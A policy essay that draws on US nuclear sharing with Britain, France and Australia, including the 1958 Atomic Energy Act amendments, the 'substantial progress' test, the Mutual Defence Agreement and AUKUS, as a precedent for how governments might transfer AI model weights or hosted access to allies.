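# Restricted technology sharing among allies as a precedent for controlled transfers of AI

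## The three arrangements and the choices a supplier faces

In a controlled transfer, one state (the supplier) gives another (the recipient) all or part of a technology, with conditions on how it is used, protected and passed on. Most states guard their strongest military technologies too closely to do this often, but the United States has done it with nuclear technology in three quite different cases. It has exchanged weapon designs and reactor technology with Britain since 1958. In the 1970s it secretly advised France on missiles and warheads. Under AUKUS, a partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, it and Britain have agreed to share submarine reactors with Australia. Governments whose companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) may have to decide whether to share those systems with allies and on what terms, and the nuclear cases show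 the terms one supplier chose.

### Why share, and what could go wrong

Allies who expect to fight a war together have to plan it together, and they plan badly when only one of them may discuss a weapon. Eisenhower (1954), in *The President's News Conference*, recalled that as a commander he had "very seriously suffered" from being unable to talk to allies about weapons and tactics. The previous December he had approved a policy paper from the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign affairs. Lay (1953), the council's executive secretary, issued it as *Disclosure of Atomic Information to Allied Countries*. Its reasons for sharing information mostly served American interests. Better-informed allies would take a sensible part in joint planning, run their own civil defence and so lighten the American burden in war, and keep helping the United States to buy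 uranium ore. They would also be readier to support the United States in a crisis, which would give it "greater freedom of action to use atomic weapons as required".

Avoiding duplicated work was another reason to share technology. Eisenhower's *Annual Message to the Congress on the State of the Union* (1958) called it "wasteful in the extreme" for allies to spend talent and money on problems their friends had already solved.

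Sometimes a supplier shares because refusing has failed to stop the recipient. Washington at first opposed the French nuclear force, but France built it anyway. According to *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, by the French strategist Bruno Tertrais in WMD Junction, President Nixon then concluded that if the United States could not stop the programme, it might as well take a stake in it. Helping would strengthen the West's deterrent, give the Americans more information about French forces, and keep France in the Western camp.

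The first danger of sharing a technology is that it will spread beyond the recipient. The recipient's laboratories may have spies in them, or the recipient may hand the technology to a third party, which is called an onward transfer. The council's working assumption, in Lay's paper, was that leakage to the Soviet Union of anything the allies learned "would be very high". It therefore weighed each category of information separately and withheld the design and manufacture of weapons altogether. Some sixty years later, Britain and the United States wrote into the preamble of the amended *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (2014) that the spread of weapons technology, to states or to groups within them, endangers both nations.

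A recipient can also keep every secret and still act against the supplier's interests. Tertrais writes that the Kennedy and Johnson administrations feared each new nuclear state made it more likely that someone would drag the United States into a nuclear war. Suez had given some grounds for that kind of fear, although no American nuclear technology was involved. In 1956 Britain, which by then had a few atomic bombs of its own, joined France in trying to topple Egypt's president and take back control of the canal, against the wishes of its closest ally, the United States. Anglo-American talks on sharing bombing plans and stationing missiles in Britain stopped.

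### How the wartime partnership ended

The British and Americans had tried to guard against both dangers as early as 1943. Britain was ahead at first. Its scientists set out the steps to a uranium bomb in July 1941, and its leaders then showed no enthusiasm for President Roosevelt's offer of a joint project, as the historian Andrew Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. A year later the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, Britain could not spare the steel for even a pilot plant, and the Americans had become reluctant to let the British in. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 set the terms of cooperation for the rest of the war. The two countries pooled their work, and each promised not to tell any third party about it or use the weapon against anyone without the other's consent.

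The sharing was still uneven. Under the agreement, scientists working on the same research exchanged everything, but exchanges on designing and running large plants needed case-by-case approval. That distinction mattered after the war. According to a State Department memorandum, Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, the American, British and Canadian leaders agreed in November 1945 on "full and effective cooperation". Prime Minister Attlee took this to include help with reactors that make plutonium, the other bomb material. President Truman replied that it covered only basic science. American officials also disliked the idea of helping to put such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. Roosevelt and Churchill had privately promised in 1944 to keep collaborating after Japan's defeat, but this didn't help Attlee because Roosevelt had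 told nobody in his own government about it.

Congress then settled the question. Senator Brien McMahon's bill to put atomic energy under civilian control had at first offered the prospect of some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946, while the bill was still in Congress, news broke of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and a British physicist from the wartime project, Alan Nunn May, later went to prison. The bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, on 1 August 1946. The text, reprinted in Udell's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (1976), made no exception for Britain. It barred the new Atomic Energy Commission from supplying bomb material to any foreign government. It also ruled out exchanges of information with other nations, even on industrial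 uses, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Act created the legal category of Restricted Data, which covered the making and use of atomic weapons, the production of the material for them, and the use of that material to generate power. Anyone who disclosed such data with intent to injure the United States could face execution.

Britain got the bomb despite the cut-off. Attlee's government secretly began its own programme in January 1947, and Britain tested a device in October 1952. The United States also resumed some sharing because it needed uranium. In January 1948 it struck an interim deal with Britain and Canada that gave it most of the available ore and ended the wartime agreement, including Britain's veto over the bomb. In return, Britain received information in nine agreed areas, though less than it wanted.

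The fear of leaks, however, was justified. In February 1950 Klaus Fuchs, head of theoretical physics at Britain's atomic research centre, was exposed as a Soviet spy who had passed on what he learned at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Donald Maclean, the embassy official who had told the Americans that Britain would build atomic weapons, defected in 1951. Fuchs had gathered his material under the wartime partnership, so the 1946 Act came too late to protect it.

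Congress loosened the rules in two steps. The 1954 Act let allies receive data for training in the use of atomic weapons and in defence against them, and for judging an enemy's atomic strength, according to Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954). The change was modest. While the bill was in committee, a Pentagon witness complained that the draft would let allies learn only the external size, weight and shape of existing weapons, the New Zealand newspaper *Press* reported in *Designs of A-Weapons* (1954). Britain signed an agreement under the new law in 1955, and Eisenhower approved passing some Restricted Data to Australia in an agreement published in 1957.

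The larger step followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in the autumn of 1957, which left the American defence establishment feeling vulnerable. Prime Minister Macmillan went to Washington that October. In the *Declaration of Common Purpose* (1957), he and Eisenhower called national self-sufficiency "out of date", and Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. They also restated both of the old worries, saying they wanted to prevent the "indiscriminate spreading" of the capacity to make nuclear weapons and to make sure that no nation misused the power it had. The amendment became law on 2 July 1958 and allowed the transfer of weapon information, certain weapon components and naval reactors. Britain and the United States signed their agreement the next day.

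### Britain, France and Australia

That agreement, *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), is usually called the Mutual Defence Agreement and came into force on 4 August 1958. The two governments agreed to exchange classified information, including information that would improve each other's weapon designs, and the United States agreed to the sale of one complete submarine propulsion plant, with fuel for ten years. Neither would transfer an atomic weapon. They have amended the agreement several times since, and in November 2024 extended it indefinitely.

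The United States helped France in secret. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the programme in 1989 and dated its start to 1973, but papers later published by the analyst William Burr put it at 1970–71, according to History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance* (2011). American officials advised the French on ballistic missiles and on the more delicate subject of warheads. For warheads they used "negative guidance", which meant commenting on French ideas, for instance by indicating that an approach would not work, without handing over designs. The legality of this help is still disputed. Ullman held that officials had got round the atomic energy laws, and Tertrais thinks they may have broken the spirit of those laws and at times the letter. The White House insisted that the cooperation had always been lawful, as the Los Angeles Times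 reported in *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. A 1985 agreement widened the exchange and put it on a regular legal footing.

Unlike the other countries involved, Australia has no nuclear weapons or nuclear power stations. The three AUKUS governments announced their partnership on 15 September 2021, and a first agreement, in force from February 2022, allowed them to share only information about naval reactors. Its replacement took effect on 17 January 2025 and runs until 2075. It also permits the transfer of propulsion plants, with the nuclear fuel inside "complete, welded power units", as the Congressional Research Service explains in *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The United States has a similar arrangement for naval reactors with only one other country, Britain.

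### Information, objects and advice

A supplier can help in three ways, and a single arrangement can combine them. It can give information, such as designs, test data and manufacturing methods. It can give a finished object, such as a reactor. Or it can give advice or a service, with its own people answering questions, criticising plans or doing work for the recipient. Britain received information and an object, France received mostly advice, and Australia is to receive objects and the information it needs to operate them.

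The forms differ in how much control the supplier keeps. Information costs almost nothing to copy, and the recipient can build on it for decades. Once the recipient's engineers have understood a design, asking for the drawings back achieves little. An object stays in one place, so the supplier can count, seal and inspect it and, if the agreement allows, demand its return. The recipient can also use it without learning how to make another. Lay's 1953 paper drew the same contrast, calling controls on material and equipment "more dependable than controls over information and ideas". A supplier that gives advice can decide each time how much to say, and can stop, but the recipient keeps the advice already given.

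Recipients see the forms differently. Churchill, back in office in 1951, thought Britain "should have the art rather than the article", meaning the knowledge of how to build atomic bombs but not the bombs. His scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, soon persuaded him that Britain had to keep making its own.

AI models fit this scheme, except that a trained model resembles both information and a finished object. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, called model weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable computers and can alter it. The weights resemble information because they are a file that can be copied perfectly, and they resemble a finished object because they are ready to use. A state with a bomb design still has to build factories and produce plutonium, but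 a state with a model's weights can use the model the same day if it has enough computing power. The weights do not include the data and methods used in training, so the recipient may be unable to build a successor.

Hosted access is a service in which the recipient uses a model that runs on computers the supplier controls. The recipient sends requests and gets answers back, while the weights stay with the supplier. The supplier can record the requests, refuse some of them, or end the arrangement.

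Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples, to suit it to a task or change how it behaves. If the supplier fine-tunes a model for an ally and keeps it on its own machines, that too is a service, and the supplier can see what the ally asked for. An ally that holds the weights can fine-tune the model unaided, including to remove limits that the developer trained into it.

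Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities. It lets a recipient use a service it has already been given to build a model it owns. The nearest nuclear parallel is the French case, which History News Network likens to a game of twenty questions. Someone who may only ask and listen can still, with enough good questions, work out much of what the other side is holding back.

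### The supplier's choices, in order

A supplier must first decide who qualifies, and there have been few candidates. Tertrais doubts that any country besides Britain and France could have received the help that France did, because no other was both a formal ally of the United States and a recognised nuclear power. AUKUS shows that the requirements can differ between submarine reactors and warheads.

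The supplier next decides what form its help will take. This decision limits its later choices, because a supplier that has handed over designs has fewer ways to enforce any other terms than one that has delivered a sealed machine.

Then the supplier must decide what the recipient may pass on, and to whom. The usual rule is originator consent, which bars the recipient from passing anything on unless the state it came from agrees. The 1943 and 1958 agreements both restricted onward transfer, and the American law behind AUKUS requires US consent to it.

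The last choice is how dependent the recipient will be, and here the two sides' interests diverge most openly. In *Nuclear Cooperation with France*, a memorandum to Nixon's national security adviser Henry Kissinger, Sonnenfeldt (1973) counted it as an advantage that the proposed help would create "a degree of French dependence" and let Washington control the pace from then on. Cherwell had argued the recipient's side to Churchill in 1941, before there was any agreement, writing that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy". According to Nonproarchive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024), the United States withdrew all but basic technical support between 1963 and 1971, while Britain was not testing weapons, and British officials in the 1980s still worried that the cooperation could stop.

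## Deciding who qualifies and the "substantial progress" test of 1958

When Congress reopened nuclear sharing in July 1958, it set conditions that any friendly country could in principle meet, without naming the allies it had in mind. The hardest condition, which applied only to help with weapons, required a country to have already made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Britain met this condition. France asked whether it did too after exploding two devices early in 1960, and was told that it did not.

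### What the 1958 amendments allowed

The US Congress' *Public Law 85-479* (1958) introduced the conditions by amending the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a panel of nine senators and nine representatives, wrote the bill itself and recommended it to both houses. The testimony in the US Congress' *Hearings on Amendment to Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1958) opens with Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme.

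Section 91c of the amended Act covers transfers of equipment and materials, while sections 144b and 144c cover information. Under section 91c, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, the president may authorise the sale, lease or loan of military reactors, fuel for those reactors, nuclear material for weapons, and certain non-nuclear weapon parts, but not complete weapons. A country must have made substantial progress to receive either the non-nuclear parts or the nuclear material for weapons. To receive the material, it must also need it to improve its ability to design, develop or build weapons. The substantial progress requirement does not apply to submarine reactors or their fuel.

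The section treats parts of a weapon differently from parts of the system that carries it. Gerald Johnson, a Defense Department official, described carrier parts such as the lugs and pylons that attach a bomb to an aircraft, and dummy bombs for training, at a hearing printed as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961). An ally with no weapons programme may receive such equipment if it will not contribute significantly to the ally's ability to design or make a weapon.

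Section 144b sets similar rules for sharing information but has no progress test. It keeps the 1954 Act's permission to share Restricted Data for planning and training, and extends it to data for developing aircraft or missiles that can carry American weapons. Before 1958, the section banned sharing anything that would reveal important information about the design or manufacture of a weapon's nuclear components. The 1958 amendment removed that ban and allowed design information to be shared where one of the listed purposes required it.

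Section 144c covers information for a country's designers and engineers. Data on military reactors can go to an ally that has never worked on a weapon, but data on weapons can go only to a country that has made substantial progress in developing them and needs the data to improve its own. The test therefore reverses the Act's main restriction, because a country that has not passed it cannot receive equipment that would significantly help it build a bomb, while a country that has passed can receive weapon data only if the data will help its weapons program.

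All military recipients must meet further conditions, whatever they request. A country must be taking part with the United States in an international arrangement, which in practice means an alliance, and must be making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence. The president must also find that the cooperation will promote "the common defense and security" and will not pose an "unreasonable risk" to it. "Common" is misleading here, because the US Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) defines the phrase as the common defence and security of the United States.

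The president has to make this finding about each proposed transfer as well as about the cooperation as a whole. In 1959 Eisenhower delegated the task jointly to the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and kept only the cases on which they disagreed. Kennedy took back some of this authority in August 1961 by requiring that any finding about planning and training information go to the president, who had fifteen days to stop it.

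Under section 123d, the government must put a military agreement before Congress for sixty days while Congress is in session. In 1958 Congress could block an agreement during that time by a concurrent resolution, which needed only a vote in each house. Since 1985, according to the U.S. Code, it has had to enact a joint resolution, which a president can veto. Congress therefore has less power to block agreements like the one with Australia than it had in the 1950s.

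### How much progress was enough

The Act does not define "substantial progress", but the Joint Committee defined it in the report it sent to Congress with the bill. A country had to be able to make a variety of weapons on its own. It also had to have built and run the necessary laboratories, factories and test site, with trained people in each. Neither theoretical knowledge of weapon design nor testing a limited number of weapons would be enough.

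The president had good reason to treat the committee's report as law, although it was not legally binding. Every military agreement went to the same committee for review, and its members could ask both houses to reject any agreement that went beyond what they had meant.

Britain would have qualified under almost any definition of "substantial progress". By July 1958 it had tested more than a dozen devices, including hydrogen bombs, and was making weapons in its own factories. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had done as much. The committee's point about a limited number of tests could matter only to the next country to develop nuclear weapons, and France was the obvious candidate. John Graham, an AEC commissioner, explained the policy behind the requirement to the committee in 1961, saying that the United States wanted to discourage the spread of weapon design and manufacture "to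 any additional nation".

### France asks whether it qualifies

France tested its first bomb in February 1960 and a second in early April. On 11 April the AEC's chairman, John McCone, met officials of the French atomic energy agency, the Commissariat à l'Énergie Atomique, in Paris. The American embassy recorded the meeting in *Despatch From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* (1960).

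Couture, a French official, asked how the two tests would affect France's eligibility as a nation that had made "substantial progress". McCone replied that the statute and the committee's report did not allow him to conclude that France had made enough. Couture also asked whether the Americans would like to send a mission to see how far France had got. McCone saw no advantage for France in a visit for the time being.

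The French also wanted help with underground tests. McCone objected on diplomatic grounds, because the United States was discussing disarmament and an end to testing at Geneva, and helping an ally to test would make it look insincere. He added that published American reports already contained all the essential information a French mission might receive. Francis Perrin, the senior scientist on the French side, then suggested that with American help on underground tests, France might be able to join an agreement to stop testing much sooner than it otherwise could. After a colleague intervened, Perrin had to add that this was only a personal opinion.

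Bertrand Goldschmidt, another of the French officials, asked whether France had a better chance of getting enriched uranium for weapons than information on how to make them. France was building its own enrichment plant, and Goldschmidt stressed how much it would cost. McCone promised nothing, but thought it might be possible to treat the two differently, and that the climate could conceivably have changed enough by the following year for a favourable answer. It is hard to see how such a sale could have gone ahead under the existing law, because section 91c applies the substantial progress test to uranium for weapons just as section 144c applies it to weapon data. If France's two nuclear tests were too few to qualify it for the data, they were also too few to qualify it for the uranium.

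### What France could have instead

France had already received one form of help without having to pass the test, because uranium for a reactor did not count as help with weapons. At the NATO summit of December 1957, the Americans had raised the prospect of helping allies with nuclear submarines. Section 91c would have let them sell France a reactor, as they did Britain, but France got only fuel. The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes an agreement of 7 May 1959 under which the United States would sell France enriched uranium over ten years for a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor. The agreement came nine months before France's first bomb test.

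The submarine project had its own legal problem, which Perrin raised with McCone at the Paris meeting. France had only one facility where it could test how the fuel withstood radiation, and a separate agreement with the United States on peaceful uses forbade using that facility "to further any military purpose". Perrin asked whether the Americans could test the fuel instead. McCone expected difficulties but thought the two sides could find a solution, which was a much more encouraging reply than Couture had received about weapons.

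France could also receive information on how to use American weapons. The *Airgram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*, sent in January 1960, explains that French forces would eventually have access to NATO's stockpile of American atomic weapons in Germany and could not train for this without Restricted Data. On 9 April the department told its embassy in Paris to open talks on an agreement, according to a State Department note on the negotiations. Two days later, in Paris, McCone told the French that they did not qualify for help with their own weapons.

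The United States and France signed the training agreement on 27 July 1961. It closely followed agreements that the United States had made with West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Italy, none of which had nuclear weapons. The French air force could learn to load an American bomb, test it once it was on the aircraft and monitor it in flight. The agreement ruled out the transfer of weapons, their non-nuclear parts, and nuclear material. The State Department's witness confirmed to a congressman that the French would learn how to use the bomb but not how it was built. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* records that Belgium signed an agreement for mutual defence purposes in May 1962.

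Kennedy sent the French agreement to Congress on 7 September 1961, too late for the required sixty-day wait to finish before the session ended. With the Soviet Union threatening West Berlin, he asked Congress to waive the wait so that French training could go ahead. Five days later, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held a public hearing that lasted little more than an hour. Senator John Pastore, the vice-chairman, explained that members had already settled the same questions in closed session and were asking them again for the record.

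The hearing is more revealing about the mutual defence condition. France had withdrawn its navy from NATO command and refused to host American nuclear weapons unless it had complete control of them. American air force units had left the country. Representative James Van Zandt plainly doubted that this amounted to a "material contribution". The administration answered that President de Gaulle had stood firm over Berlin and at the failed summit of 1960, and that this had helped the American president make the required finding. An ally can evidently disappoint the United States in several ways and still meet this condition if Washington wants the agreement enough, whereas McCone had much less discretion under the substantial progress test.

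Pastore also pointed out that signing the agreement did not oblige the United States to hand over any particular information. American officials would decide what to release from time to time in light of French security, which Pastore called "day-to-day, cautious supervision".

### Britain, France and Australia, clause by clause

The table applies the Act to Britain in 1958, France in 1960 and Australia in 2024, the year before its current submarine agreement took effect. "Open" means that the substantial progress test is not a barrier. The country would still have to meet the other requirements, including an agreement and a presidential finding.

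| Kind of help | Section | Progress needed? | Britain, 1958 | France, 1960 | Australia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon design information | 144c(1) | Yes | Open | Barred | Barred |
| Non-nuclear parts of weapons | 91c(1) | Yes | Open | Barred | Barred |
| Nuclear material for weapons | 91c(4) | Yes | Open | Barred | Barred |
| Planning and training information | 144b | No | Open | Open | Open |
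| Parts of the carrying system | 91c(1) | No | Open | Open | Open |
| Military reactor information | 144c(2) | No | Open | Open | Open |
| Military reactors | 91c(2) | No | Open | Open | Open |
| Fuel for military reactors | 91c(3) | No | Open | Open | Open |

The columns for France and Australia are identical because the Act treats any country without a working weapons industry as having made no progress. France had exploded two bombs and was building a plant to enrich uranium, while Australia has never had even a nuclear power station.

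Britain met the other conditions easily because it belonged to NATO and hosted American bombers. Its agreement took effect after only a month because Congress had cut the waiting period to thirty days for the session then under way.

Whether France met the remaining conditions depended on what it wanted. The president was willing to judge that supplying uranium for a reactor and training in handling American bombs were reasonable risks. McCone's answer meant that nobody had to decide whether helping with French warheads would also have been a reasonable risk.

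Australia has been an American treaty ally since 1951, so it meets the requirement for an international arrangement. It fails some of the other clauses, but it does not need what they allow. It also faces one requirement that did not exist in 1958. Since 1978, section 123 has required countries without nuclear weapons to keep all their peaceful nuclear activities under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a condition of continued American supply. The sixty days passed without Congress enacting a resolution against the agreement.

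### Whether the test discourages new nuclear states

The argument for the test is that it keeps American help from creating a new nuclear power. A country with its own warheads, factories and test site will remain a nuclear state whatever its ally does, so better designs may make its weapons safer, cheaper or more destructive, but they don't add to the number of nuclear states. The same designs could save years for a country still struggling to build its first bomb. The United States also stands to get more back from an advanced partner. Section 144c allows it to "communicate or exchange" data on reactors, but only to "exchange" data on weapons.

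One objection to the "substantial progress" requirement is that it rewards persistence. A government that ignores Washington for long enough might qualify for help with weapons, which a government that stops its weapons work to please Washington never will. Couture's question suggests that French officials did see their nuclear tests as a kind of credit, but that doesn't mean France tested in order to earn it. The French programme was well under way before Congress wrote the 1958 amendments, and it continued after McCone's refusal. The requirement is also a poor incentive because it is so demanding. A country has to pay for laboratories, factories and a series of nuclear tests before it gets anything, and by then it needs the help much less.

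A better objection is that the "substantial progress" test left the United States little to bargain with while France's decisions were still open. Perrin had hinted that France might sign a test ban sooner. He also told the Americans that France had spent "very sizeable" sums on its enrichment plant but would not make the heaviest commitments until late in 1960. An American offer of uranium might have changed that decision, but McCone could not make one, and France went on to build the plant. De Gaulle wanted a force independent of Washington, so the offer might well have failed, but the law kept anyone from trying. A rule that gave AI model weights only to allies already able to train comparable models would have the same drawback.

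The test did not keep American advice from France for ever. In 1961 Graham told the committee that the United States had never helped the French design or test weapons. *Memorandum from Theodore L Eliot Jr. to Henry A. Kissinger* (Eliot, 1971) concerns the committee's hearing ten years later on planned talks with France about nuclear safety. By then France had tested a hydrogen bomb and might have met the committee's definition, but the Nixon administration chose to help France with warheads in secret.

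### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty added

The 1958 test was a rule of American law, which Congress could change. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made part of the same policy a commitment to other governments. Under Article I, each nuclear-weapon state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient, and not to assist, encourage or induce any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them.

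The ban on transferring weapons covers transfers to every country, including Britain. It changed little for the United States, since the 1958 amendments had not allowed such transfers. The ban on assistance is meant only to prevent new nuclear states, so one nuclear-weapon state can still help another with weapon designs, as the Americans were already doing with Britain. It also does not stop a supplier from giving a non-nuclear ally a submarine reactor, provided this does not help the ally get a bomb.

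The treaty also uses a different test, counting a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. France met that deadline, and the House of Commons Library's *Nuclear weapons profile* (2026) describes it as one of the five recognised nuclear states, although it did not join the treaty until 1992. Because the date is fixed, a country can no longer earn the status by persisting with its programme. The treaty's test also ignores how advanced a programme is. A single explosion before the deadline was enough, whereas McCone considered two tests too few in 1960. India, which first tested in 1974, could argue today that it has made substantial progress in the American sense, but under the treaty it is still a non-nuclear-weapon state, like Australia.

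## How the United States and Britain exchange weapon designs

Britain passed the "substantial progress" test, so its 1958 agreement could include the weapon data that American law kept from every other ally. The text, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), has only twelve articles and names no weapon designs. Baroness Chalker, a British minister, told the House of Lords that the agreement was "an enabling measure" which did not oblige Britain to collaborate on specific projects (Hansard, 1995). Since the summer of 1958, officials and scientists from the two countries have decided what to share under it one exchange at a time.

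### What the agreement allows

Under Article I, a government may send something only if it has decided that the cooperation will promote its own defence and security without putting them at unreasonable risk. American law already required the president to make this finding, and Article I requires it of both governments.

Article II has two paragraphs on sharing information, which differ in who decides what is shared. Under Article II.A, the two governments jointly decide what classified information is necessary for defence planning, training people to use atomic weapons and defend against them, judging an enemy's capabilities, developing the aircraft and missiles that carry the weapons, and designing military reactors. Article II.B covers weapon information that would improve the recipient's own ability to design, develop and make weapons. The supplier consults the recipient about this information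 but decides alone whether to share it. Britain can therefore ask for an American design and argue that it needs it, but the United States decides whether to provide it.

Under Article III, the US government would authorise a company to sell Britain one complete submarine propulsion plant with spare parts and, for ten years, replacement fuel. Britain would also receive the classified information needed to design, manufacture and operate such a plant. In return, it accepted liability for any accident once the equipment had left the United States.

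Article V sets the two main limits. Neither country may transfer an atomic weapon to the other, although the agreement's definition of a weapon excludes any separable means of carrying it, so a missile without its warhead does not count. The recipient may use what it gets only for "defense plans in the mutual interests of the two countries", unless both agree on a civil use. The article does not specify who judges the mutual interest or provide for inspections. It also gives neither side a veto over the use of a weapon, unlike the 1943 agreement. The Americans were relying heavily on British good faith less than two years after Suez.

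Articles VI and VII, which cover security and passing on what is received, are stricter. In Article IV, each side declines to guarantee that its information is accurate or complete, so a recipient needs people who can check what it is given.

Article IX gives the supplier rights to inventions the recipient makes using its information. If a British government scientist uses American secrets to invent a better component, Britain must give the United States the rights to that invention in America, including any patent. It must also give the United States a free licence to use the invention elsewhere for American government purposes and for mutual defence. Britain keeps a free licence for its own government's use. For inventions mainly useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy, the American licence covers every purpose, and the United States may extend it to others. The same terms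 apply when Britain is the supplier.

### Parts and nuclear material

The 1958 agreement covered little besides information and the reactor. Ten months later, on 7 May 1959, the two governments signed the *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (UK Government, 1959), which added weapon parts and nuclear material. It took effect on 20 July.

The new Article III bis let the United States send Britain non-nuclear parts of weapons and weapon systems to improve British training and readiness. It also let the United States send nuclear material for military reactors, and for weapons if the Americans judged that Britain needed it to improve them. Britain could send nuclear material and equipment to the United States for military purposes. Prime Minister Macmillan told the Commons that Britain would be able to buy parts of weapons "other than the actual warheads"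 (Hansard, 1959).

That exception is narrow. Britain could buy non-nuclear parts under one paragraph and nuclear material under another, but only if it produced the finished warhead itself. Because transfers of whole weapons were banned, Britain did the last stage of the work and remained responsible for it.

The amendment controls material more tightly than the original agreement controls information. A recipient may use nuclear material only for the purpose for which it was supplied. If the material gets mixed with the recipient's own, the recipient must set aside an equal amount for that purpose. This rule works because quantities of the same material are interchangeable and inspectors can weigh them. The agreement has no equivalent rule for a design that British engineers have combined with their own ideas.

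The amendment also closed a loophole in the agreement by requiring each government to tell the other when it wants to buy weapon components or materials from a firm in the other's country. The notified government can then check whether the purchase involves secrets and whether its own laws allow it.

### How the laboratories exchange information

Most of the exchange takes place between Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment at Aldermaston and three American laboratories: Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Their scientists meet in Joint Working Groups, each covering one area of physics, engineering or materials. The fullest public account of these groups comes from critics of the agreement. *US-UK nuclear weapons collaboration under the Mutual Defence Agreement* (Chamberlain, Butler and Andrews, 2004), written for a disarmament research group called BASIC, compiles British ministers' answers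 to persistent questions from members of Parliament. It reports 43 working groups over about thirty years, of which 16 were still active. Their subjects included warhead physics, explosives, computer codes, manufacturing, the response to accidents and nuclear terrorism.

Scientists also travel between the two countries. In 2002 Aldermaston sent 313 people to the United States under the agreement and received 485 visitors. In the year to March 2004, British visitors to American sites included 219 to Los Alamos, 205 to Sandia, 116 to Livermore and 41 to Pantex, the plant in Texas that assembles American warheads. These figures count some people more than once and don't measure what anyone learned, but they show that the Americans thought Aldermaston worth visiting.

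In 2004 a permanent staff of only five people in Washington and three in London handled the administration, at a cost of about £470,000 a year. Senior officials from both countries meet at regular "stocktakes" to review the work.

Beyond discussion, Britain can place packages of work with the American laboratories, and the two countries run experiments together. In February 2002 they carried out Vito, a subcritical test, at the Nevada test site. Such a test uses nuclear material but stops short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. More recently the two countries have been developing new submarine warheads alongside each other. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American agency responsible for warheads, called the American W93 project "separate but parallel" to Britain's, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The mutual defense agreement*.

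### What Britain got

American and British weapons scientists held their first meeting under the agreement in Washington in late August 1958, within a month after it took effect, and met again in New Mexico in September. Britain gained from these talks almost at once. Edwin Plowden, the head of Britain's atomic energy authority, and William Penney, who led its weapons work, told Macmillan that American knowledge would soon let Britain build up a stock of advanced bombs, both small and very large. Chamberlain and colleagues take this from the historian Lorna Arnold's *Britain and the H-Bomb*.

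The clearest result was Red Snow, a British version of the American Mark 28 warhead that British engineers adapted to their own materials and manufacturing methods. From the early 1960s, the Royal Air Force carried it in a free-fall bomb and a missile. The hydrogen bombs that Britain tested over the Pacific in 1957 and 1958 had helped persuade the Americans to share their designs, but they never entered service because the American designs made them unnecessary.

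The evidence about later warheads is more limited. Military Wiki's *1958 US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement*, an unofficial encyclopedia article, cites evidence that the warhead on Britain's Trident missiles resembles the American W76 or is even based on it. Neither government has published enough to settle the question.

The American company Westinghouse supplied the submarine reactor to Rolls-Royce for HMS Dreadnought, Britain's first nuclear-powered submarine. The Queen launched Dreadnought in October 1960, and it joined the fleet in April 1963. Britain had been developing its own naval reactor, but buying one got a submarine to sea sooner and taught British industry how to build the next reactor. HMS Valiant entered service in 1966 with a reactor made in Britain. By 2014 Article III had been expanded to cover propulsion plants and parts in general, and the current text allows either country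 to sell them to the other (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*).

Britain also gained access to the Nevada test site, where it carried out 24 underground tests between 1962 and 1991. An article in Aldermaston's own journal, quoted by Chamberlain and colleagues, credits American data with helping Britain bring warheads into service with "far fewer nuclear tests" than any other recognised nuclear state. That holds for France, which carried out about 210 tests to Britain's 45, but not for China, which also carried out 45.

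### The plutonium barter

The best-documented exchange is of nuclear material. Between 1960 and 1979, Britain sent the United States 5.37 tonnes of plutonium in three batches and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The figures come from *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, a historical account that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2000.

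| Batch | Years | Plutonium sent | British reactors that made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barter A | 1960–1969 | 0.5 tonnes | Military |
| Barter B | 1964–1969 | 4.1 tonnes | Military and civil |
| Barter C | 1975–1979 | 0.8 tonnes | Military |

In the barter, Britain gave up almost a third of all the plutonium that Aldermaston acquired up to 1999, considerably more than the 3.51 tonnes in the British military stockpile that year. The two countries also sent each other 0.47 tonnes of plutonium in separate transfers that remain secret.

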